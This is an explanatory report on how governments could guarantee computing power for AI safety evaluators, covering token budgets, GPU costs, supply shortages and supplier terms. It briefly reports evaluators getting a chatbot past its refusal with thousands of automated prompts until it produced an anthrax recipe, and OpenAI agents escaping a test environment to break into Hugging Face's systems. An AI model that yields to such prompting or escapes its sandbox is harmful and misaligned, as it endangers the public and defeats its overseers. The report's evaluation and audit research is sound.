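# Securing computing power for AI safety evaluators when suppliers may refuse to serve them

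## Who tests AI systems and where their computing power comes from

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, or whether it behaves in ways its makers never intended. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models. Outside evaluators in government institutes, non-profit organisations, universities and auditing firms test them too, because few buyers or governments want to rely on a developer's own claims about safety.

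All these evaluators need computing power, or "compute". AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a thorough test may run a model thousands of times. The chips, the cloud servers that house them and access to the most advanced models come almost entirely from private companies, which can ordinarily choose their customers. These companies may not want to serve an evaluator whose findings could delay a product. Governments therefore face the question of whether they can guarantee evaluators compute even if suppliers don't want to provide it.

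### The evaluators and who pays them

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government, tests advanced models before and after their release and says it receives £66 million a financial year. Much of its work is adversarial. A New York Times article republished in The Indian Express describes how four of its staff got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct questions, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced the recipe. AISI has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they trained their models. In October 2026 the finance ministry promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

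Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The centre was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST now uses that name in its notices. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

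The ratio varies slightly with the exchange rate and the funding figures used. At the rate in the New York Times article, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times the $10 million figure for CAISI. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's current funding at $11.0 million, which lowers the ratio to eight. They also describe a request to raise that funding to $28.0 million in 2027, which would still be less than a third of AISI's. FedScoop reported that a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Congress had not settled the funding by mid-November, when the relevant spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still a committee draft.

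Budgets may understate the gap in compute. In addition to its £66 million budget, AISI lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public compute, including the supercomputer Isambard-AI. Public compute is computing power that a government owns or pays for and allocates to chosen users. The £1.5 billion is the value of the whole national programme, which AISI shares with many other users, so it can't be added to the institute's budget.

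Donors support most of the non-profits. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, by the length of the tasks they can complete. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the preceding six months, according to *AI evaluation and safety research*, a profile on the site of the conference organiser AI Engineer. METR takes no money from AI companies but does accept free use of their models. Some donors now fund compute separately. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that tracks AI progress, lists on its *Funders* page a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for its "Compute budget", alongside far larger sums for general support.

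University researchers depend on grants, and a grant that pays for a doctoral student may buy very little machine time. The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI leads for research on making AI systems behave as intended, therefore offers up to £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud service as well as cash, according to the UK government. The credits help researchers afford machine time, but they still depend on Amazon to provide it.

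Auditors are evaluators that check a developer's claims or legal compliance and give a formal opinion, much as accountants do with a company's books. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a sector of for-profit and non-profit auditors with deep access to information that developers do not publish. In accountancy, the audited company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also observe that developers who grant non-public access today usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also, they find, substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Relying on the developer for compute as well gives the developer another way to influence the auditor.

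### Tokens and chips

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Who holds this file determines what kind of computing power an evaluator needs.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on machines that it controls or approves. The evaluator sends text to those machines over the internet, and the model's reply comes back as text. The evaluator pays by the token, a unit of about three-quarters of an English word. A short question costs almost nothing, but testing an agent can cost much more because every command the model issues and every reply it reads adds to the token count. AISI, for example, has tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Evaluators need repeated attempts at such a task to get a reliable result, and each attempt adds to the bill.

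The other kind of compute is chips that the evaluator controls, whether it owns them or rents them from a cloud provider. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip running for one hour. Evaluators need these chips mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also need their own machines, often ordinary ones, to host test environments, such as a simulated corporate network for an agent to attack. When a test produces fifty thousand transcripts, staff cannot read them all, so evaluators commonly use a second model to grade the first model's output. An evaluator that wants to keep its results from the developer has good reason to run that second model itself.

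Studying a model's internals also requires chips. Researchers who want to know whether a model is concealing something may examine the numbers that pass between its layers as it produces an answer. An ordinary connection to a closed model returns the answer but not those numbers. With an open-weight model and enough GPUs, the evaluator can record all of them, or alter some and see what changes.

Few evaluators can rely on only one kind of compute. A hacking test on a closed model uses tokens supplied by the developer and machine time supplied by the evaluator, and a shortage of either will stop it. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, a UK government minister told AISI to test models wherever they come from, "open or closed".

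### Why a government computer cannot run a closed model

A state with a large enough supercomputer may well have all the computing power it needs to test open-weight models. To run a closed model on that supercomputer, it also needs the model's weights, which no amount of hardware can reconstruct. Training a substitute would produce a different model with different dangers. The developer would have to copy the weights onto the government's machines or install them there under its own security controls. Developers are reluctant to do this because anyone who steals the weights has the entire product and can strip out its safeguards.

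Model access is permission to use a model or look inside it, whereas compute access is the capacity to run something, in a given quantity. In April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced but withheld from the public for fear of its skill at finding security flaws. No other such organisation could use Mythos, however many chips it had. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment for which METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those models ran inside the companies, so METR needed the companies' permission to reach them.

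The opposite shortage, in which an evaluator has access to a model but cannot use it enough to do its job, is easier to overlook. A developer may give an evaluator an account but cap the number of tokens it can use in a day, so that a test designed for a week would take a year.

In the United States, developers choose whether to let the government test their models before release. CAISI has a part in the administration's framework for this testing, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, but the executive order of June 2, 2026 behind that approach only allows developers to offer the government access, for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced in November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, that would make reviews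 compulsory by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to the models it covers before their first release. Such a law would give reviewers permission to test, but whether they had enough computing power to do so would depend on what else the law, or a contract, required.

### From the chip maker to the evaluator

The supply chain starts with chip makers. The largest is Nvidia, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls "the world's leading AI chipmaker". Its chips go to cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computers in their data centres, as well as to developers and to governments that build their own machines. Developers also rent vast amounts of computing power from cloud providers, and sell the use of their closed models to others. For an evaluator, a supplier is any company in this chain that sells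 or grants computing power.

A refusal is possible at every sale. Nvidia can decline an order or quote a delivery date so distant that it amounts to a refusal. Sometimes the law prevents a sale. US export controls already restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Lau and colleagues describe a push in Congress to tighten them.

A cloud provider can reject a customer, or suspend one whose hacking test looks like a real attack. It may also have no capacity left to rent. Anthropic pays the AI company SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month for the entire capacity of a single data centre. AISI's annual budget would last about two days at that rate. An evaluator can lose its place to buyers of that size even if no supplier means to exclude it.

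The developer, at the end of the supply chain, can withhold a model, limit its use or close an evaluator's account. If the model is closed, the evaluator cannot get it elsewhere, because nobody else has the weights. An evaluator of an open-weight model can run it without anyone's permission and can try another cloud provider if one refuses. An evaluator that uses a government computer does not need a cloud provider, but the government must still buy chips from a chip maker.

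### What would count as a guarantee

A guarantee means that an evaluator receives a stated amount of compute by a stated date, even if the supplier objects. Without a stated amount and date, a supplier can comply by providing very little compute or by waiting until next year. If the promise lapses when the supplier objects, the evaluator has no more protection than an ordinary customer.

A UK government policy paper undertakes to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI, but the sentence gives no quantity or date. Priority access to a public supercomputer is valuable, but it guarantees a place in the queue rather than a set number of GPU-hours. Free tokens from developers are a weaker guarantee still. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots with some access and compute credits. METR added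 that evaluators ought to have formal arrangements and access commitments, which it did not yet have.

The date may be the hardest of these terms to meet. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, the government would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government didn't finish in time. Computing power that arrived after day 60 would be too late for that review, regardless of the amount.

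Governments can secure computing power for evaluators by owning or funding computers, or by signing contracts that reserve private capacity in advance. They can also require developers to supply the compute for audits of their own models. Failing that, they can compel suppliers through the US Defense Production Act, European legislation or competition law. Foreign governments may oppose any of these measures, since chips, cloud services and models all cross borders.

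## How much computing power an evaluation needs

A guarantee of computing power has to specify an amount, which evaluators find hard to set in advance. A test that asks a model a thousand short questions may use less than a million tokens. When the model works as an agent, the evaluator must also set a token budget, which limits how long the model can keep trying before the attempt counts as a failure. This budget affects both the cost of the test and its result.

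### What larger token budgets reveal

Researchers at AISI measured the effect on seven benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five of the benchmarks: TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (mathematics), HealthBench (medicine) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects). They added AISI's existing results from two hacking benchmarks, which covered an overlapping set of ten models. One consists of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is AISI's 20-hour attack on a corporate network.

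The researchers capped each attempt at between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with its own summary and carried on. On the five main benchmarks an agent could also submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times. In half of those attempts it learned whether each answer was correct. The gains over the budgets that evaluators usually publish were uneven:

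| Benchmark | Usual budget per attempt (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. For those benchmarks, 1 million tokens is the top of the usual range, and a lower starting point gives a very different figure. On mathematics and academic questions the improvement was about 22%, although testing on Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million tokens. HealthBench scores hardly changed because all six models had levelled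 off within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

Models get better at hacking when they can use more tokens. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that all these tasks were beyond the models, and they include some of the hardest intrusions in the set. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. An increase that large could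 take a model past a danger threshold that it had seemed well below in a test with a smaller budget.

### Why an early stop gives a lower bound

The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose that in attempt *i* the agent reaches its best score, *s*ᵢ, after using *κ*ᵢ tokens. With a budget of *t* tokens, the attempt earns

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark score is the average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all attempts. As *t* grows, each attempt's score can rise once and never falls, so the average never falls. Suppose that four of ten attempts would succeed, after 2, 6, 18 and 40 million tokens. A budget of 10 million tokens gives a score of 20%, and a budget of 50 million gives 40%. With the smaller budget, eight attempts fail, and the evaluator cannot tell the two that needed more tokens from the six that would never succeed.

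This scoring rule is generous, since it credits an agent for a correct answer at any point in an attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. The rule makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether the break-in worked.

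To look for signs that the budget was large enough, an evaluator can compare the model's score at the cap with its score at half the cap. If the score is still rising, the result is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. If the score has levelled off, the limit may still come from the set-up rather than the model. AISI's researchers used one simple piece of software to connect the models to their tools, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

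The shortfall grows as models improve. Evaluators often describe an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. AISI estimates that, at an 80% success rate on hacking tasks, the leading models have a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizon is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that kept its evaluators on a fixed budget would therefore underestimate both the current danger and how fast it was rising.

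### Longer tasks take more tokens

How many tokens should an evaluator plan for? AISI compared the time a skilled human would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it. The comparison covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. The relationship fits a power law:

tokens needed ≈ *c* × (human time)ᵃ, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0,

where *c* is a constant. If *a* is 1, a task twice as long takes twice the tokens. If *a* is 0.7, it takes about 1.6 times as many. Because AISI used the cheapest success for each task, wasteful agents do not explain the pattern.

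AISI also offers a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Under this rule, token use rises faster than the fitted law allows. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with *a* at 1 it should take 60 times the tokens rather than a thousand times. The law predicts at most 60 million tokens for a 40-hour week when extrapolated from The Last Ones, which has 20 hours of human work and took 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has checked it only for software and hacking. A budget for week-long tasks could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

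### Evidence that more tokens can be wasted

Other studies have found that agents often waste extra tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding problems. When they ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also reports diminishing returns and an eventual plateau.

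These findings are compatible with AISI's. Bai and colleagues compared runs by how much computing power the agent happened to use, and an agent that is stuck uses a lot. AISI raised the limit and counted the successes that came late. Most long attempts may waste money, but an evaluator has to pay for them to find the late successes.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares one long attempt with several independent attempts at the same total cost. Once an agent has summarised its earlier conversation a few times, its performance improves no faster, and often more slowly, than if the evaluator started again and kept the best result. That is a good reason to divide a budget among several attempts, but it doesn't reduce the total budget.

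The attempts also cannot be very short. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that split the same token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the short attempts did better once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent has to find its way around a large body of code, they did better only at 23 million tokens or more. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

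### What agent evaluations cost

A single attempt is fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. The expense comes from making many attempts at many tasks with many models.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compiles the costs of several evaluations. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that tests agents under uniform conditions, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once. Running everything eight times, enough to measure how reliably each agent performs, would cost about $320,000. Evaluating one agent on PaperBench, where it must try to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. Researchers have cut the cost of older benchmarks made up of single questions a hundredfold or more by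 using only the most informative questions. The best comparable methods for agents cut costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, since even one task can involve hours of work.

Some evaluators now allow large budgets for a single run. METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000 a run on speeding up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. Academic budgets are usually much smaller. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each agent had ten hours, one older Nvidia chip and 5 million tokens. METR researcher joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* that many published scores are too low because benchmark builders cannot justify the expense of longer runs. On one benchmark, models get at most a few dollars' worth of tokens for tasks that would take a human a few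 hours and cost hundreds of dollars in wages.

Testing the newest models may keep getting more expensive even as the price of a given level of performance falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the cost of running benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, while the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of three to 18 each year because the models were larger and used more tokens to reason. Companies that only want last year's performance benefit from the falling price, but safety evaluators face the rising one because they have to test the newest model, often with a larger budget than before. A guarantee of a fixed sum of money would therefore probably pay for less of the necessary testing every year.

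### Is access to models the real shortage?

One objection is that evaluators mainly lack permission to examine models, and more compute would do them little good. This is plainly true in some cases. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

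Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount this episode in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and then report an experiment. They trained small neural networks, known as probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied the auditor's access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's output. The next level added the numerical scores behind that output, and the highest added the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the model's calculation. Data was the number of queries the auditor could put to the model, and compute was the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the probe. They trained probes 64 times for each combination and mapped the combinations that gave equally good audits. The map shows where an auditor can make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another.

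The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer only yes or no, with varying gaps. The probes used between 4 and 100 queries and had between 500 and 200,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little reason to examine the internals.

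The second audit tested whether a probe could detect a dishonest developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. It used 1,500 more classifiers. The researchers scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no output stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or parameters. Access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little, and larger probes rarely helped.

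The third audit is the closest to AI safety work. It tested how well probes detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and access to deeper layers added almost nothing. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

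These probes were trained on one kind of lie, in which the instructions told the model to deceive. On other kinds, the average score of the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Training on more transcripts often lowered scores on these other kinds, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of their training examples. More access also lowered scores for some kinds of lie, but a larger probe still helped slightly.

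The experiments support the objection for two of the three audits. An auditor looking for manipulation or lies should ask for access first, because a larger probe is a poor substitute. But probe size says almost nothing about how much of the scarce computing power an evaluator needs. Even the largest probe had hundreds of thousands of times fewer parameters than the biggest language model it might be used on, and an ordinary computer could train it. Probe size also leaves out the computing power the researchers needed to run the language models and record their hidden layers. Their "data" measure is closer to a token budget, since every query uses tokens, but 3,000 replies of a thousand tokens each would total 3 million tokens. AISI allows more than 16 times that for a single attempt at a hacking task.

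AISI's results can show how many tokens tests of agents and dangerous abilities need, because its researchers changed the token budget while holding access constant, and the models' measured abilities changed with the budget. Goyal and colleagues' results cannot show this because they did not test agents or dangerous abilities. Access matters most for finding out what a model conceals. Tests of what a model can do over many hours depend heavily on tokens.

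### Two test cases

Two worked examples, one for each kind of compute, show what a guarantee would have to supply.

**Case A** is a hacking evaluation of a closed model. The evaluator sets 200 tasks, runs each ten times and allows 50 million tokens a run, the same cap that AISI used for its capture-the-flag tasks:

200 × 10 × 50 million = 100 billion tokens.

Evaluators need to run each task several times because success is partly luck. If an agent succeeds in 5% of runs on average, an evaluator who runs the task once has a 95% chance of missing the ability. With ten runs, the chance is still about 60% (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

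The price depends on the mix of token types. Developers charge most for output, the text a model writes, and less for input, the text it reads. They charge least for cache reads, which are input the model has already processed and can reuse. An agent rereads its whole conversation at every step, so cache reads accumulate. In runs by one Claude model, Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest category at every stage of the work.

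According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million tokens of that model cost $8 as input, $40 as output and $0.20 as cache reads. The prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* are $10, $50 and $1. For 100 billion tokens, that gives:

| Assumed division of tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 95% cache reads, 4% new input, 1% output | $91,000 | $185,000 |
| 80% cache reads, 15% new input, 5% output | $336,000 | $480,000 |
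| No caching: 99% input, 1% output | $832,000 | $1,040,000 |

The cheapest division is a reasonable guess for a well-run agent. It comes to about $45 a run on Fable 5.2, within the range AISI paid in March. The bill could be lower, since a run can end as soon as the agent succeeds. It could also be somewhat higher, because OpenAI charges $12.50 rather than $10 per million tokens for storing new input in the cache, which would add up to $10,000. Anthropic has offered half-price batch processing on its Mythos 5.1 model, but this suits grading transcripts better than running agents, because an agent cannot send its next request until it has the reply to the previous one.

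Case A would cost $91,000, which is about 1% of CAISI's annual budget and 0.1% of AISI's. The $600,000 compute grant that Epoch AI received in July would pay for six such evaluations with caching, but would not cover even one without it. Most university groups cannot afford an evaluation of this kind. Government institutes can afford one for a single model, but they have many models and versions to test.

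Speed may be harder to secure than money. To finish case A within a 30-day review, the developer's machines would have to process about 3.3 billion tokens a day, or nearly 39,000 a second. If its account were limited to 100 million tokens a day, the evaluator would need 1,000 days. The terms would also have to specify how tokens are counted. *Agent in a Bottle*, for example, counts a cached token as a tenth of an ordinary input token, so a budget of 5 million tokens could cover up to 50 million tokens read from cache.

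An evaluator with enough money and speed would still need the supplier's permission. Anthropic automatically redirects many cybersecurity requests from Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model. Security teams can apply for fuller access to several Anthropic models. Without that access, an evaluator could pay for 100 billion tokens to test Fable 5.2 and use some of them testing Opus 4.8 instead.

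**Case B** is a study of an open-weight model on chips that the evaluator controls. It uses 64 chips day and night for six weeks:

64 chips × 42 days × 24 hours = 64,512 GPU-hours.

The evaluator might run hacking tests, record the model's internal calculations and retrain copies to see how easily someone could remove the safeguards. Just loading a large model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, takes at most 336 GPU-hours to run once. Case B would cover 192 such runs.

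*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, from April 2026, assumes that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. At that price, case B would cost about $161,000. Rental prices can rise quickly when chips are scarce, and each extra dollar an hour would add $64,512 to the total.

The evaluator also needs all the chips at the same time. To finish in 30 days instead of six weeks, it would need 90 chips. With only 16, the study would take 24 weeks.

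## How private suppliers turn evaluators away

An evaluator that can afford either test case still has to find a willing seller, and US law largely lets sellers choose their customers. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised that a private business may decide whom it deals with, so long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Competition law has some exceptions, and civil rights law forbids refusals on grounds such as race or religion, but neither gives evaluators special status. Chip makers, cloud providers and AI developers have no general federal duty to serve anyone who pays and follows their rules, as railways and telephone companies do.

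A contract gives the evaluator more protection because it obliges the supplier to provide the chips it promised. But suppliers usually write the contract, and their standard terms let them suspend a customer for a wide range of reasons. If a supplier breaks the contract, a court will normally award money rather than order delivery, and damages that arrive a year later cannot help an evaluator finish a 30-day model review.

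### Higher bidders and long waits

Midha and Harris (2024), in *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile*, describe a start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that had a signed contract for a set number of GPUs in 2023 or 2024. Shortly before delivery, the supplier postponed the order for three months because a larger buyer was willing to pay triple the agreed rate. Andreessen Horowitz had a reason to publicise the delay, since it runs a programme that finds GPUs for the companies it invests in, but Midha and Harris attribute the delay to ordinary market forces and do not allege hostility.

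The market was tight again in 2026. The price of renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis, which published the piece in April, is a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent. By October 2026 its figures showed a 60% rise over twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. If that rise began at $1.70, the price had reached about $2.72, and the cost of case B had risen from $110,000 to $175,000 in a year.

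Prices rose faster for the newer H200 (160%) and B200 (120%) than for the H100 (35%) from January to October 2026, according to figures from the data provider Ornn reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

An evaluator that accepted these prices might still have found nothing to rent. SemiAnalysis describes a search for 64 H100 or H200 chips, the same number as in case B. Half the providers it asked had sold out, and most providers had no chips of that generation coming off contract. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. An evaluator that started looking in April could therefore have waited four or five months for chips it needed for six weeks.

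Some suppliers stopped answering. Krea, a start-up that makes image-generation models, had leased several hundred of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six months at $2.80 an hour each. When it wanted more, it couldn't reach the sales staff at some cloud companies, according to Digital Today. The companies later quoted much higher prices and demanded a three-year commitment. Krea ended up paying about $3.70 an hour, 32% more than before. An evaluator that gets no reply has no decision to appeal, and may lose weeks before it realises it has been turned down.

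Providers had commitments to other customers, but they also chose whom to serve first. The Information reported in April that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting GPUs to their own teams or to bigger customers. The shortage arose partly because buyers had reserved more capacity than they needed, fearing they would lose access later. Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026) cites a report that 95% of the GPU capacity set aside at thousands of organisations sat idle. The report is by Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud waste.

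Brokers can find some of this spare capacity. One of them, San Francisco Compute, found servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Hindustan Times reports that start-ups in a hurry have signed with providers that lack proper security. An evaluator whose transcripts may contain working attack code can't safely do the same.

Developers ration tokens as well. In late March 2026 Anthropic limited how many tokens users could spend during weekday peak hours, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, another Wall Street Journal article, carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic's programming interface, through which customers' software reaches its models, was also down for nearly 23 hours in the 90 days to April 8, or about 1% of the time.

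Even so, a single evaluation is a small job for a large developer. OpenAI's interface was processing 15 billion tokens a minute in late March. If OpenAI counts tokens in the same way, the 100 billion tokens in case A would amount to less than seven minutes of that traffic. A new model may run on far fewer machines, so limited capacity could still be a fair reason to refuse an evaluation before release, but it is hard to see how it could justify refusing one for a model already on general sale.

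### Contracts too large for a short study

Cloud providers can also price out a small customer by setting a minimum order. Toward the end of 2025, CoreWeave, one of the largest specialist AI cloud companies, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, as Hindustan Times reports. Microsoft's minimum for Blackwell chips was 1,000 of them for a year, according to Exame. Here is what those terms would mean for case B, at the H100 contract price from March and the Blackwell hourly price of $4.08 from April:

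| Purchase | GPU-hours | Approximate cost | Multiple of case B's GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B: 64 H100s for six weeks | 64,512 | $152,000 | 1 |
| 64 H100s for three years | 1.7 million | $4.0 million | 26 |
| 1,000 Blackwell chips for one year | 8.8 million | $35.7 million | 136 |

The Microsoft minimum would cost more than three times CAISI's annual budget. Even the three-year contract, which looks more manageable at $4 million, could require a $1.2 million deposit, nearly eight times the price of the study. Providers often want up to 30% upfront, according to Hindustan Times, and some also ask for a guarantor.

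In theory, the evaluator could sign a three-year contract and rent out the chips whenever it wasn't using them. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers who divide up their clusters and sublet them. But the research group would then be running a small chip rental business, and it could lose a lot of money if rents fell.

Exame reports that Microsoft also had a "use it or lose it" policy, which let it revoke access to servers left idle for a few hours. That policy suits a company serving customers around the clock much better than an evaluator, who may run a large batch of tests and then spend days reading the results before deciding what to run next.

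The closest documented parallel to case B is a start-up backed by Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 the start-up needed 120 GPUs for two months and couldn't find a suitable contract. That is roughly 175,000 GPU-hours, under three times the size of case B. Y Combinator responded by arranging a cluster for its start-ups.

Raghuram and Xu (2026) explain in *Investing in Volta* that providers build data centres mostly with borrowed money, and that lenders want five-year commitments from customers who are sure to pay. Raghuram and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz and were announcing an investment in a company that sells compute to start-ups, so they gain if readers think the existing market fails small buyers, but SemiAnalysis gives much the same account of the lending. Start-ups get funding for about 18 months at a time, and many evaluators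 rely on one grant or annual budget at a time. These evaluators look like risky customers to a lender even when nobody objects to their work.

### Terms that forbid the testing

A developer with plenty of computing capacity may still forbid safety tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the rules of seven AI companies as they stood in early 2024. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others required customers to accept terms that ruled out many standard methods, such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The companies wrote these terms to deter criminals but made no clear exception for researchers.

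Little had changed by late 2025. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI that November. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included breaching a model's guardrails. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek banned attacks on computer systems, and the first two also specifically banned weapons development. Terms with fewer bans aren't necessarily more permissive. Davidson and colleagues found that vague terms leave researchers guessing whether a company would approve of their work, and that companies change their terms at irregular intervals.

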